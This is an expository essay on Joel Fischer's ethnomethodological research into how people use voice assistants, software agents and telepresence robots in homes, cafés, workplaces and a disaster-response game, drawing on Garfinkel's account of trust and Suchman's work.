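# Joel Fischer's ethnomethodological approach to studying AI and autonomous systems in the wild

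## Fischer's research and the ideas behind it

Joel Fischer is Professor of Human-Computer Interaction at the University of Nottingham, in the School of Computer Science and the Mixed Reality Lab. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Fischer studies systems that act partly on their own, such as voice assistants, software agents and robots, and what happens when people use them in homes and workplaces. He and his colleagues often record people using such a system in a real setting and then study the recordings closely. On the University of Nottingham's *Joel Fischer* page, he describes studying technology deployments "often with an ethnomethodological and conversation analytic lens", two terms that come from sociology.

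Companies and governments want to know whether people trust AI, and a common way to find out is a survey. Fischer instead observes what people do when they have the system in front of them and a task to complete.

### From phone interruptions to responsible AI

Fischer's doctoral research had little to do with AI. In *Understanding receptivity to interruptions in mobile human-computer interaction*, Fischer (2011) asked when it is best for a phone to interrupt its owner. In the first experiment, he sent people text messages over two weeks, some at times they had picked and some at random. The content of a message significantly affected how people received it, but letting them pick the times had no significant effect. A second experiment timed notifications to the end of a call or a text. People's behaviour favoured that timing, though their self-reports and interviews gave a more complicated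 picture. The third study took place at a theme park, where visitors used a phone application called Automics to make photo stories of their day. Visitors liked location-based prompts that came in slack moments, but so many prompts were redundant that people soon ignored them.

Fischer next studied software agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf. The ORCHID project, which ran from January 2011 to June 2016 according to his University of Nottingham research page, was on "human-agent collectives", in which people and software agents work together. Fischer studied these collectives in home energy use and disaster response. The UK's research councils funded the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub from September 2020 to August 2024, with Fischer as research director. Responsible AI UK, a national research network, began in May 2023 and has funding until March 2028.

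His role in that network has changed. Fischer's University of Nottingham biography still lists him as Research Pillar Lead, but Bashar Nuseibeh, a professor of computing at the Open University, became chair of the research pillar in July 2025, according to RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). RAi UK's committee page now lists Fischer as "Cornerstone PI", the principal investigator of Cornerstone, a research programme led by RAi UK's postdoctoral researchers.

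### What a queue shows

Ethnomethodology, founded by the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, is the study of the methods people use to make everyday activities orderly and understandable to one another. For example, customers in a bakery can form a queue without a line painted on the floor. People coming in look for the last person, stand behind them, face the counter and stay close enough to show that they are waiting. If someone stands off to one side looking at the loaves, the next customer asks, "Are you in the queue?" If someone walks straight to the front, the others stare or say something, and that person will probably give a reason ("I only need a bag").

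The queue lasts as long as people keep doing these things. Ethnomethodologists call it a practical accomplishment, meaning something people bring about through what they do in a particular situation. They also call it accountable, meaning that those involved can see, understand and explain it. Anyone can see that the woman in front is queuing, and she can tell them so if they are unsure and ask. In everyday English "accountable" suggests blame, and the others may well blame the person who pushes in, but they can do so only because everybody could see that there was a queue.

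People in the bakery also rely on background expectancies, the rarely stated assumptions that hold in familiar settings. They all assume, for example, that one person holds one place and that someone who turns round to talk to a friend is still waiting. When a father steps out of line to fetch milk, the people behind him decide with a nod or an objection whether he keeps his place, because "first come, first served" does not cover his case. Jarske (2016), in *Social Beings and Social Actions*, a master's thesis on Garfinkel, makes the general point that people use norms as a resource for making sense of what others do, and that norms do not determine what people do.

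Fischer explains these ideas in about a page of his doctoral thesis. He starts with a question from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, about how people can understand one another if each person's experience is their own. He answers that they do so through the accountability of their actions, and he quotes Garfinkel's explanation of the word, "observable-and-reportable". The method follows from this answer, because actions that people make visible to one another are also visible to a researcher with a camera.

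Conversation analysis is the close study of recorded talk, turn by turn, to show how people produce and understand actions such as requests and answers. Burns (2025), in *Sacks and Garfinkel, Early On*, recounts that its founder, Harvey Sacks, worked sometimes with Garfinkel and sometimes independently in the 1960s and 1970s. Suppose the person by the loaves answers the question with "No, go ahead". The reply shows that they heard a request to get past as well as a question of fact. Analysts don't have to guess what anybody was thinking, because each turn shows how its speaker understood the one before. A silence would also be informative, since an answer was due, so analysts time pauses to a tenth of a second. Watson (2009), in *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust*, reports the sociologist John Heritage's view that ethnomethodology shows the work of making a setting orderly,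 while conversation analysis shows how systematic the procedures are.

Researchers work "in the wild" when they study people where they live or work, pursuing their own purposes, rather than in a laboratory. Fischer's thesis gives two main reasons for doing so. People work out what they are doing as they go, with whoever is there, and a laboratory removes most of what they rely on to do this. Findings from a real setting are also more likely to hold in real settings. The drawback is that participants are scattered and the data is fragmentary, so the researcher must piece it together afterwards.

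### Garfinkel's account of trust

Garfinkel (1963), in *A Conception of, and Experiments with, "Trust"*, began with games, because games have explicit rules. When a bridge player puts down a card, the others see the ace of spades played to a trick. They do not see a piece of pasteboard change position. They see a move because they take it that everyone at the table is playing bridge, and Garfinkel split that assumption into three "constitutive expectancies", which Jarske sets out:

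1. A player expects to choose from the moves the rules allow, whatever he or she happens to want.
2. The player expects the same to hold for the others.
3. The player expects that the others expect it of him or her.

Garfinkel uses "trust" to mean acting on these shared expectancies, which makes joint action possible. In the wording Jarske quotes, the player "takes for granted the basic rules of the game", makes moves that others can recognise as moves, and treats their moves the same way. Trust does not cover every rule. Watson gives the example of mixed doubles in tennis, where the rules permit a hard shot at an opponent's body but club players frown on a man aiming one at a woman. A man who does so is behaving badly, but everyone can still see that he is playing tennis.

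Garfinkel had his students deliberately break the deeper kind of rule, a procedure now known as a breaching experiment. They asked someone to play noughts and crosses, let that person go first, then erased the person's mark, moved it to another square and made their own, without any sign that this was odd. They reported up to 253 plays. Some opponents decided it was a joke or a new game. Opponents were most disturbed when they tried to make the move fit the game they thought they were playing. Children between five and eleven stayed bewildered longest, and expressions of distrust appeared throughout the reports at every age.

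Garfinkel moved on from noughts and crosses to ordinary life because adults can walk away from a game more easily. In 25 reported conversations, students refused to accept any remark as clear. When an acquaintance asked one student how his girlfriend was feeling, the student asked whether he meant physically or mentally. A few turns later the acquaintance asked, "Are you sick?" Other students behaved at home like polite, formal lodgers for between 15 minutes and an hour. According to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, nine of 49 students could not carry this out, and the families of the rest reacted with astonishment, bewilderment and shock.

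These are weak experiments. The students reported on their own friends and relatives and had no comparison group, so the reports cannot be used to judge how common or how strong an expectancy is. They do establish that the expectancies exist and that people treat a breach as something the other person must explain. Watson, who prefers the word "interventions", defends them as teaching exercises as much as research. He also concedes that not everyone counts the 1963 paper as fully fledged ethnomethodology.

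Researchers who use questionnaires instead treat trust as a person's attitude. They ask how far people agree that a system is, say, reliable, and add up the answers into a score. The sociologist James Coleman's model of trust as a calculated bet is similar. In his model, one person trusts another when the probability that the other is trustworthy, multiplied by the potential gain, exceeds the probability of betrayal multiplied by the potential loss. Garfinkel's trust is already in place before anyone rates or calculates anything. Watson therefore accuses the attitude and risk researchers of changing the subject, and thinks that deciding afresh each time whether to trust would be "a recipe for inaction". He seems right about the bakery, but his criticism seems less damaging to questionnaires than he supposes. He concedes that trust can sometimes result from calculation, and it is reasonable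 to want to know a person's opinion of a system, even though that opinion doesn't show what the person has to take for granted to get anything done with it.

Garfinkel's account is difficult to apply to machines because the third expectancy requires a partner who expects something of me. Turowetz and Rawls (2021), in *The Development of Garfinkel's "Trust" Argument from 1947 to 1967*, require even more, since they read his "Trust Conditions" as a minimum of equality and reciprocity. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't obviously offer either, yet people do speak of trusting machines. Watson transcribes a television interview from a motorcycle race, just after a bike had broken down at speed. The former champion John Reynolds first gives reasons for confidence (the team is excellent and supplies excellent machinery), then goes beyond them by saying "you've just got to trust" what is around you.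 The rider's trust in the bike is partly trust in the people who prepared it, which may be one way around the difficulty. Others have considered the question for AI. For example, *Dealing With Daemons* (2024), a chapter on autonomous systems that is not Fischer's work, starts from Garfinkel's paper.

### From the photocopier to a claim about trust

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman encountered a version of this problem while studying how people used a photocopier. In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, Suchman (2021) recalls doing the research at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, for a dissertation submitted to Berkeley in 1984. The dissertation became a well-known book, *Plans and Situated Actions*, in 1987. She filmed pairs of newcomers trying to make copies on a machine with a built-in help system. The designers had assumed that a user has a goal and follows a plan to reach it, so the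 machine displayed the next instruction whenever its sensors detected the expected step.

Suchman laid out the recordings in four columns: what the users did that the machine could not detect, what it could detect, what it displayed, and the designers' reasons for the display. The first column contained nearly everything that would have shown a human helper that the users were lost, such as their talk and their puzzled looks at the machine. When an instruction appeared a second time, users could not tell whether to repeat the step or whether they had done it wrong. They treated the display as a reply to what they had just done, as they would in conversation, but the machine could not detect most of it.

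Suchman was arguing against cognitive science. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the 1985 report that preceded her book, she contrasted the view that plans prescribe action with the view that plans derive from "situated action", what people do in the circumstances they find themselves in. She quotes Garfinkel on people who must come to terms with a situation whose facts they cannot fully know in advance. Anderson (1998) called the book "a pivotal moment" in the understanding of what social science could offer system design. He ran a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge, so he was hardly a neutral judge, but later events at PARC support his view to some extent. Szymanski and Whalen relate that Suchman started a group there in 1989 that made ethnography, the first-hand study of people in their own settings, a permanent part of PARC's work. Fischer later interned at PARC, and his thesis cites Suchman's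 book among the reasons for studying people outside the laboratory.

The account of trust comes from Garfinkel, and Suchman brought ethnomethodology to computing. In his thesis, Fischer adopts the idea of accountability and the practice of observing people in the wild, but his subject is receptivity to interruptions, which he calls a psychological construct and measures partly by asking people. His position on trust has to be inferred from later studies, which he wrote with colleagues and often did not lead. Roughly, it is that researchers must look at what people do with a system to find out what trusting it and using it amount to.

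Recordings of people with voice assistants, agents and robots would support this claim if they showed ways of relying on a system, checking it or working around it that no attitude score would have predicted. The claim would be much weaker if scores predicted conduct well, or if conduct were ambiguous in the cases that matter. For example, a worker who follows a robot's instructions because the manager insists may look the same on film as one who is glad of the help. Fischer accepted a form of this objection in 2011. He quoted a warning that researchers who only watch behaviour learn nothing about how people experience what they are doing, and in his experiments he prompted participants during the day to report on their experience.

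## Recording and analysing talk with voice assistants

Between 2017 and 2019, Fischer and his colleagues published several studies of people talking to voice assistants such as Siri and Amazon's Alexa. Martin Porcheron was lead author of the two papers that introduced the recordings. Voice assistants suit the method because a microphone picks up most of what people do with them.

### Getting the recordings

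Porcheron, Fischer and Sharples filmed three groups of four friends in a neighbourhood café in Nottingham for *Do Animals Have Accents?* (2017). Each group met for up to ninety minutes, with two cameras on tripods, an audio recorder on the table and a researcher sitting among them. The researchers set no tasks. They asked the friends to socialise and, when an occasion came up, to use the assistant on their phone or tablet instead of typing. They recorded 3.6 hours of video, in which people spoke to an assistant 123 times in 40 separate episodes.

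The participants were real friends in a real café, but they knew that the researchers wanted them to talk to their phones. The researcher also joined in. In the episode that gave the paper its title, Lilly's phone keeps failing to answer her question about animals, and the researcher takes out his own phone and asks the same question.

Homes are harder to film because nobody can predict when a family will use a smart speaker. For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues therefore recorded only sound. They gave five households an Amazon Echo (a smart speaker with the Alexa voice assistant) for a month. Three were couples and two were families with two children. Four households put the Echo in a kitchen or dining area, and one put it in a living room.

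The team built a second device, the Conditional Voice Recorder, to sit near each Echo. It listened all the time but kept only the most recent minute of sound. When it detected the word "Alexa", it saved that minute and recorded the next one, continuing for longer if the word came up again. Lights showed when it was listening and when it was recording, and the household could switch it off with a button. If somebody asked for a game, a log of commands would show only the request, but the recording of the minute beforehand shows what the family was doing and who objected.

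The team collected just over six hours of audio containing 883 requests, many of them within 185 longer sequences. Because they did not film, the Echo recordings lack a good deal of the visual detail captured in the café video, which shows friends leaning towards a tablet and a man holding his phone so that his neighbour can see the screen.

### From recording to analysis

The next step is to choose episodes. In the café study, the researchers watched the video many times and marked each stretch in which someone used an assistant. For the Echo paper, they took every example from one household, which they call the Kent family, and presented these as clear cases of what they had found across all five. This step is the most open to doubt, since readers can't see the sequences that were left out. The data record, also titled *Voice interfaces in everyday life*, reduces this problem a little because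 it offers anonymised transcripts for download, and researchers may be able to get the audio on request.

The next step is transcription. The transcripts give the lengths of pauses and use square brackets for overlapping talk, capitals for loud speech and colons for stretched sounds. The timings are less exact than they look. After one of the son's requests, the pause is 1.6 seconds in the 2018 paper but 1.2 seconds in a 2019 paper on the same recording, perhaps because people were laughing. The difference matters little, because the analysis relies mainly on the order of the turns and on much longer silences.

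Finally, the analyst goes through the transcript and asks how each speaker understood the previous turn. The Kents had had their Echo for about a week when they sat down to dinner on Mother's Day. Susan, the mother, says she would like to play Beat the Intro "in a minute", a game in which the Echo plays the first seconds of a song and the players name it. Her son Liam groans. Susan says "Alexa", and in the 1.1 seconds before she names the game, her husband, Carl, quietly says "yeah". He then reminds Liam that it is Mother's Day. Susan tells Liam to keep eating his "orange stuff". Carl tells him to eat the green stuff too, and is still mentioning the brown stuff as Susan tries Alexa again.

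Susan announces what she is about to do, and by phrasing it as a wish she leaves the others room to object. Liam's groan shows that he takes it as a plan that includes him. In his reminder, Carl treats the choice of game as hers, at least for today. Her request to the machine is accountable, in Garfinkel's sense, to the whole table. Carl's "yeah" falls in the gap that Echo users leave after the wake word, the word that makes the device start listening. Porcheron and colleagues repeatedly found that people treated "Alexa" as a complete unit of talk, after which someone else could add a word.

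The game doesn't start, so Carl asks for it himself, and five seconds of silence follow. The daughter, Emma, takes the silence as a failure and says, "She didn't like that." She tries again, adding the word "play", and in the gap after "Alexa" Carl wonders aloud whether they have the right name for the game. The Echo asks whether they want a station for "b b intro", and Emma says no. When Susan tries again, the laughter round the table dies down as she says "Alexa", but 4.5 seconds of silence follow and she sighs.

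Conversation analysts call this "repair", meaning whatever people do to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The Kents changed the wording, the pronunciation and the person asking. They also kept quiet for one another, which would help the Echo pick out the request and everyone hear a reply. Porcheron and colleagues avoid claiming that the family knew how speech recognition works.

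Repair was just as common in the café, where 53 of the 123 utterances were further attempts at an earlier query. People repeated the same words in 31 of them, as Lilly did when she asked "do animals have accents?" three times, the second time much louder. They reworded the other 22. For example, Julia asked her tablet for the time of sunset and got a clock showing the current time. She and her friends worked out what had gone wrong, and she then asked when the sun goes down. Porcheron and colleagues concluded that people repeat a query when they think the assistant has misheard it and reword it when they think the assistant has misunderstood.

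### Why the authors reject "conversational"

After the Echo study, Porcheron and colleagues argued that people make requests to a voice assistant and get responses from it in the middle of conversations with each other. They rejected companies' advertising of these products as things you can have a conversation with.

Their argument starts from paired turns such as question and answer. Between people, the second turn helps to settle what the first one was. If I tell you to shut the door and you reply "Are you asking me or telling me?", you call into question what I was doing, and I have to deal with that. The Echo also answered an instruction as if it were a question. When Susan told it to "set us a family quiz", it replied that it could not find the answer to the question it had heard. The people there treated this as faulty output, not as a comment on what Susan had said, and tried again.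 The designers had fixed in advance how inputs and outputs would pair up, so the people and the device weren't working it out between them.

Some evidence goes against this argument. Emma calls the Echo "she", and Liam tries saying "please", though this makes the others laugh. A year earlier, Porcheron and colleagues had themselves seen "the hallmarks of everyday talk" in the café recordings, where 42 of the 123 utterances were questions. But they also pointed out that people called the assistant "it", and that it would be rude to shout the same question at a friend and then ask somebody else to try. The later argument seems right about the Echo, but it depends on defining conversation as talk in which each turn can change what the last one amounted to, and a machine might some day meet that definition.

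Reeves, Porcheron and Fischer (2019) made this point to designers in a professional magazine article, *This Is Not What We Wanted*, where they asked whether the vision of conversing with machines was even relevant to designers' problems. *Conversation considered harmful?* (Reeves, 2019) suggested "conversation-sensitive design" as a safer aim. A designer with this aim would ask whether a command is awkward to say aloud in front of other people, and what a user could do after hearing a given reply.

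### Keeping things moving

In *Progressivity for Voice Interface Design* (2019), Fischer, Reeves and colleagues returned to the Echo recordings to study the second of these questions. Progressivity is the tendency of people in conversation to keep the activity moving forward. The conversation analysts Tanya Stivers and Jeffrey Robinson had shown that people care more about getting an answer than about getting it from the person they asked. The same thing happened in the café when Lilly asked her phone about animal accents and her friend Gary answered ("yes they do actually!") before the phone did.

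Fischer and colleagues divide each exchange with Alexa into a request, a response and whatever the user does next, which shows how the user judged the response. In one exchange, a man called Rob, alone at home, asks for a radio station. The radio starts after 3.3 seconds, and Rob says nothing because there is nothing left to do. Only a minority of the requests went this smoothly.

The failures are more useful to a designer, because some replies helped people recover and others did not. In the family quiz episode, Susan, Emma and Liam each asked the Echo to "set" a quiz. "Set" was probably the word it could not handle, but its replies about failing to answer a question gave them no reason to change it. They made progress only when Carl happened to try "enable". A different reply helped Rob, who had drawn out the word "start" when asking for white noise. The Echo replied that it was having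 trouble understanding, so he said the word more crisply and it worked. The mangled "b b intro" also helped, because it let Emma hear how the device had interpreted her words, and she rejected that interpretation at once.

Fischer and colleagues turned this into five questions for designers to ask about a reply. Could it be shorter? Does it let users tell what the device has understood? Could it explain what went wrong? Can users give more information than it asks for, and can they easily stop? These aims can conflict, since a reply that explains the trouble takes longer to hear. The café paper offered more concrete suggestions, such as having an assistant ask for a spelling, learn from the queries that had just failed, or listen for phrases like "oh no, I meant".

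The 2019 paper also suggests that engineers could make speech recognition process words as people say them, without waiting for a pause. Software could also use the third step as feedback, counting long gaps, hesitation and perhaps laughter as signs of trouble. Such feedback would be difficult to interpret correctly, because silence can mean success, as it did for Rob, or that someone has given up and left the room.

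### Voice agents built on large language models

Fischer and colleagues called their findings preliminary because the Echo worked by command and response. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) provide a test with newer technology. They were not involved in the Nottingham studies but applied the same kind of analysis to video recorded in France. Some of the video shows museum visitors in 2022 with Pepper, a humanoid robot that ran on scripted rules. The rest shows people in 2025 using ChatGPT's voice mode, which generates its replies with a large language model.

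In one recording, three men are playing cards at home. Cédric, a beginner, holds the phone and asks ChatGPT how many cards each player gets. Guillaume, who knows the game, holds up three fingers and mouths "trois". ChatGPT says ten. Guillaume shakes his head and mouths "trois" again. When Cédric tells ChatGPT that they would rather play with three cards, it replies that three is perfect to start with.

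Guillaume answers a question that Cédric had asked someone else, as Gary did in the café, but he answers silently. Rudaz and colleagues explain this by the "omnirelevance of speech", meaning that the agent may respond to anything it detects as speech, whoever it was for. They infer from OpenAI's developer documentation that the voice mode treated speech followed by silence as a finished turn.

A woman with macular degeneration was using a voice agent for the first time, to read her newspaper to her through the phone's camera. Five times she said "oui" or "d'accord" where a human reader would have taken it as encouragement to go on, and each time the voice broke off soon afterwards. After the fifth, she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, and she gave no more of these acknowledgements in the remaining few minutes.

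Many of the findings about the Echo also apply to ChatGPT. People still fit their use of the assistant into other activities, do most of the repair, and time their speech to suit software that detects pauses. Other findings applied only to the Echo and similar products. The Kents had to find the right command word, and their habit of inserting a remark after "Alexa" depended on a wake word. ChatGPT users could explain what was wrong in ordinary language. When the woman with the newspaper said that she wanted the reading and not a summary, ChatGPT agreed to read the text in full, which is close to what the café paper recommended in 2017.

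The Kents could talk about vegetables between requests without setting off the Echo. The card players had to be more careful around the newer system, which responded to any speech it detected, so they whispered, mouthed and gestured. Pepper also responded to any speech it detected, but it detected speech so poorly that visitors could usually just turn away and lower their voices.

This comparison rests on three episodes, chosen from 100 recordings with Pepper and 11 with ChatGPT, and Rudaz was one of the card players. The authors accept that they can't generalise much from single episodes. They also expect the objection that better software will remove the problem, and answer that people have to live with the products they have. That is a good reason to study the 2025 system, but we can't infer from it how people talk around later ones, and laboratories already had models that could listen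 while speaking.

### Whether description can guide design

Stuart Reeves, a co-author of the Echo and progressivity papers, has doubts about where this work leads. In *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he calls going from a study to a design a "leap", because a study describes how people manage and may not show a designer how things ought to be. Technologists also have more money, so researchers who serve them may end up studying only what technologists find useful.

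His deeper worry comes from the sociologist D. Lawrence Wieder, who argued that two research programmes can differ so fundamentally that they cannot really exchange ideas. AI researchers give everyday words such as "learning" and "recognition" technical meanings, then bring back the everyday ones. An engineer may use "hearing" to mean turning sound into text, while for an ethnomethodologist it includes what Emma did when she took five seconds of silence as a failure.

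Reeves considers several ways forward for ethnomethodologists, who could try to convert AI researchers, supply them with studies, learn the technical skills themselves, or criticise the field's concepts. He places his own work closer to supplying studies, and admits that much of what the group said about conversational AI felt like repeating Suchman and other earlier critics. He also warns that technical fields may misread or ignore such work. The Echo paper, however, received a Best Paper Award, according to Fischer's *Publications* page.

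The design papers respond to these doubts mostly by making modest claims. The Echo researchers are "loath to nail down strong practical implications" and give designers questions to consider. Fischer and colleagues say that progressivity can't supply well-defined guidelines, because what counts as progress depends on how the exchange unfolds. They concede that many of their questions resemble advice already in Google's, Amazon's and IBM's design guides. IBM's guide itself drew on conversation analysis, so it is possible to turn such analysis into design advice. But none of the three Nottingham papers tests whether people recover from trouble any faster with a redesigned assistant.

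Wieder's problem seems less serious when the fault is narrow. An engineer doesn't need a theory of social order to accept that "d'accord" can mean "go on", or to train a system not to stop when a user says it. Rudaz and colleagues point out that software can predict from statistics when speakers will change over, and so behave in line with the norms of conversation, without using those norms as people do. Researchers can identify the error by describing the talk, and leave engineers to work out the mechanism.

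The system's purpose is harder to agree on. Reeves and Porcheron (2022), in *Conversational AI*, argue that designers should care less about making AI a better "participant" and more about how people regulate it. In another Kent episode, Emma starts telling the Echo to resume some music, Susan says "no hold on a minute", and Emma finishes the command more loudly. The music starts and Emma laughs. The Echo carried out the command, and better speech recognition would not have settled whose turn it was.

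The family quiz shows the same difficulty in reverse. By the measure Fischer and colleagues propose, it went badly, because the replies were repeatedly useless and laughter counts as a further sign of trouble. But Liam was saying "please" to a loudspeaker and beeping back at it, and his family was laughing with him. Software that scored the episode by its progress would record a failed request but not the family's enjoyment.

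## Following software agents and robots into homes, teams and workplaces

Recording audio worked well for studying the Echo, but it would capture almost nothing of a program that checks electricity prices all night or a robot whose driver is in another town. Fischer and his colleagues therefore adapted their methods to each system. Some of the resulting studies are ethnomethodological, and others rely on interviews.

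### An agent for the washing machine

*Doing the Laundry with Agents* (Costanza, Fischer and colleagues, 2014) examines how people would live with electricity prices that change every 15 minutes, as they might on a grid that runs mainly on renewables. Ten UK households used a system called Agent B for at least a month. They booked washes on a web calendar that showed the predicted cost of each slot over the next seven days, coloured from green to red. The agent then chose when to charge a simulated battery, so that the machine could run on power bought cheaply even if the price was high at the time of the wash. The simulated battery lost charge over time, as real ones do, so it was best to charge it just before a wash, and the agent needed the bookings to do this.

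The prices were invented too, though they followed real figures for wind generation and national demand. To make the prices matter, the researchers gave each household a £50 budget, deducted the cost of every wash and paid out whatever was left.

Most people took to booking their washes, and the ten households ran only 26 without booking. Laura, a teacher whose partner got through several sports outfits a day, already planned her washing and called the system an extension of that. A man who worked from home four days a week found booking much harder, because he normally washed when the sun came out and couldn't say in advance when he would have a full load. Jane, who washed for her husband and daughter, put off washing her curtains on a fine day because the price was high, though she didn't know whether the weather would last. She also ran smaller loads, which saves no energy. Oscar, a student,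 booked several slots in a row so that he could decide later which one to use.

When the price of a booked wash rose too far, the agent sent a text message. Some of these messages offered a cheaper slot, which the user could accept by replying "GO". People liked the alerts, and some rebooked in the calendar, but nobody replied "GO". Oscar wanted to compare the slots himself, though he thought that with more time he would have let the planner do it.

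Yet the same people left the battery entirely to the agent. Most hardly thought about it and assumed the bookings were there to organise them. A single score for trust in Agent B would have combined a job they handed over without noticing and a choice they kept for themselves.

The study took place in the wild, in real homes with real laundry, but its analysis was not ethnomethodological. Costanza and colleagues used system logs and sorted what people said in interviews into themes, so they had no record of anyone looking at a red calendar when they had a full basket of laundry.

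Fischer also worked on home energy with people who had more at stake. The CharIoT project, which began in October 2014 according to his University of Nottingham research page, developed sensor kits for advisers who help people struggling to afford heating. In *Data Work* (2017), Fischer, Crabtree and colleagues report fieldwork on advisers using such a system in face-to-face sessions with low-income households. In the subtitle, they say that advisers and clients "make IoT data accountable", in Garfinkel's sense (IoT, the "internet of things", means everyday objects with sensors and a network connection). For example, a graph might show that a bedroom was damp for a week. The adviser may know what usually causes damp, but only the householder knows that they were drying clothes in there. They have to combine what they know before they can use the graph to decide what to do.

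### Who can overrule the planner

Fischer's group built a game called AtomicOrchid to try out new disaster-response software, since researchers can't create a real disaster for the purpose. Players run around a university campus rescuing imaginary casualties, animals, fuel and uranium from a simulated radioactive cloud as it spreads. Each player is a medic, soldier, transporter or firefighter, and each target must be rescued by two players with particular roles. Only players in a headquarters can see the whole cloud, while those outside get a radiation reading for where they are standing.

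A planning agent paired up the players and sent each pair to a target, trying to rescue as many targets as possible with the least travel. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017), in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, tried two ways of sharing control over its plans:

- **On the loop:** The agent sent instructions straight to the field players, who could accept or reject them. A rejection made it plan again. Headquarters could watch, but could intervene only by text message.
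- **In the loop:** Headquarters asked for a plan when it wanted one, could change any part of it, and had to approve it before anything went out. Field players could still press "reject", but this only asked headquarters to think again.

The researchers ran two sessions of each version. The on-the-loop trial had 16 participants, mostly students, and each game lasted 30 minutes. Four researchers with camcorders followed the teams and a fifth filmed headquarters. Their analysis was explicitly ethnomethodological, and they used game logs to find the moments worth studying.

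In the on-the-loop trial, players followed 21 of the 23 instructions that kept an existing pair together. They followed half of those that required them to take new partners after finishing a task, and 22 per cent of those that interrupted a task. They followed one of the 17 instructions to join somebody far away.

The video helps explain these figures. A player called LT is standing with three others when she receives an instruction on her phone to join NW, who is out of sight. She reads out the target number, but nobody responds. Two of the others leave together. LT walks back and forth and doesn't leave until the remaining player, CR, tells her that NW is looking for her and offers to come along. When she finds NW two minutes later, the agent has already given NW another task. The agent's plan accounted for the distance LT had to travel but not for how hard it is to walk away from a group,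 which Fischer and colleagues call a "social cost".

With headquarters in the loop, field players accepted 30 of 39 assignments and completed 28, compared with 24 of 51 accepted and 21 completed before. In one episode, the agent proposed a new target for a pair who had not both pressed "accept" for their current one. The operator saw on the map that they were already on their way, clicked "keep" and asked for another plan. The pair carried on, unaware of the proposed change.

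Headquarters also made mistakes. One operator called the agent's plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with others close to the cloud. Two players "died", and only one of the three rescues succeeded. At other times headquarters seemed to approve plans without discussion and broke up teams unnecessarily.

Fischer and colleagues prefer the in-the-loop arrangement, but their comparison is weak evidence for it. The share of targets rescued was almost the same, at about 72 per cent on the loop and 70 per cent in the loop, though the second trial had more targets. The second trial also had different players and a better phone app, as the authors acknowledge. The variation within the first trial is more informative. With the same agent and app, compliance ranged from 91 to 22 per cent depending on what players were doing and whom they were with. Players' general attitude to the agent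 seems unlikely to explain that range.

The game let the researchers keep the campus and rules the same while changing who approved the plans, and have cameras ready for each run. But nobody could get hurt, and most players were students with no training or chain of command. Real responders might leave a companion more readily when told to, or refuse more firmly. The running and the time limit put some real strain on players, but the study was only partly in the wild. Fischer's group also studied real disaster response through ethnographic fieldwork with Rescue Global, an organisation based in London.

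### Getting help through a robot

A telepresence robot is a video screen and camera on wheels that someone drives remotely. It has little autonomy, but its driver depends heavily on people near the robot. In *I can't get round*, Boudouraki, Fischer and colleagues (2020) studied how drivers get help. Ten pairs of strangers, recruited at a technology company's regional office, had three minutes to search part of the office. One partner looked for ping-pong balls on foot, while the other drove a robot from another room and looked for pieces of pink paper. Each item they found earned them extra time in a later game.

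This was an experiment, with an experimenter beside each participant, so it was not in the wild, but Boudouraki and colleagues still analysed the video using ethnomethodology and conversation analysis. They used a scale from the conversation analysts Kobin Kendrick and Paul Drew, which orders ways of getting help from explicit to implicit. At the explicit end, someone asks outright ("Can you move the chair?"). Further along, they report the trouble without asking for anything, or just exclaim or visibly struggle. At the implicit end, they get help without doing anything, because another person sees the problem coming.

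Although the task was timed, no driver asked directly for help. Three times a driver got help by reporting trouble. Seven times the partner anticipated a problem and helped, as when a man leading a robot towards the next paper pulled a chair out of its way.

One driver spotted a paper beyond an obstacle and said, "Oh, what's that?" Her partner had moved on to the next bay and didn't answer. The driver waited a second and a half, asked whether she was too far away, and again got no reply. She couldn't glance round to see whether her partner was listening, as someone standing there could have, because she saw only what was in front of the camera. She also had no way to hear how loud she was at the other end. To look for her partner she had to reverse and turn the whole robot, and she gave up on the paper. Later, with her partner close by, she said she thought there was "one over here", drove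 up to a chair and explained, "I can't get round", and her partner moved the chair.

The person in the room also had to guess what the driver could see. Another man told his partner about a paper that the robot was already approaching, and added, "I don't know if you can see it." The driver smiled and, in effect, thanked him by checking that they meant the same one. Boudouraki and colleagues think such help might start to sound patronising between colleagues who worked this way every day. Their experiment can't test this, and it made help more likely than usual by rewarding pairs for finding things together. The experiment shows how a request can fail when neither person knows what the other can see or hear.

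### Six months of visits

For *Mediated Visits* (2022), by Boudouraki, Reeves, Fischer and Rintel, Boudouraki kept a telepresence robot in her own flat from January to July 2021, partly during the COVID-19 lockdown. The authors recorded 23 visits, including 11 by her mother, eight by her partner and one by her PhD supervisors. Her 2024 thesis, *The practical realities of Mobile Robotic Telepresence*, lists those supervisors as Fischer, Reeves and Rintel, her three co-authors. The analysis was ethnomethodological, though the cameras were all in the flat and did not record what visitors saw on their screens.

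Visitors using the robot could arrive without Boudouraki answering, as she would a video call. She heard the brakes release and her visitor was already in the room. In the early months she tidied up before visits, and she put unfolded laundry behind a closed door because the robot couldn't open it. To leave, the visitor had to drive the robot back to its charging dock, and Boudouraki would walk alongside, much as a host sees a guest to the door. On one visit her mother remembered the dock only after saying goodbye, and on the way there she noticed that the electric fire was on.

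The robot was as slow and clumsy at home as in the office, but one couple found this funny. In the timed search, a driver had been unable to move fast enough to get her search partner's attention. At home, when a kitchen door began to close on Boudouraki's partner, she told him to be quick, and he screamed in mock terror as he drove through.

This is the most fully in the wild of these robot studies, since the visitors had their own reasons for coming. But it covers only one household, and the person receiving the visits was a researcher who wanted them to happen. Over time, her visitors chose ordinary video calls unless she reminded them about the robot. Her partner's main reason, which cameras in her flat could not have recorded, was that the robot was easiest to drive from a desktop computer and he didn't want to stay at his desk after working there all day.

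### Why people leave robots unused

The same problem came up on a larger scale at a global technology company that had put telepresence robots in its offices and then discontinued them. For *There is a Bit of Grace Missing*, Boudouraki, Reeves and colleagues (2023) interviewed people there about why the robots were used so little. Staff could already combine office and remote work, saw limited value in the robots, and had work spread over several places, which the robots did not suit.

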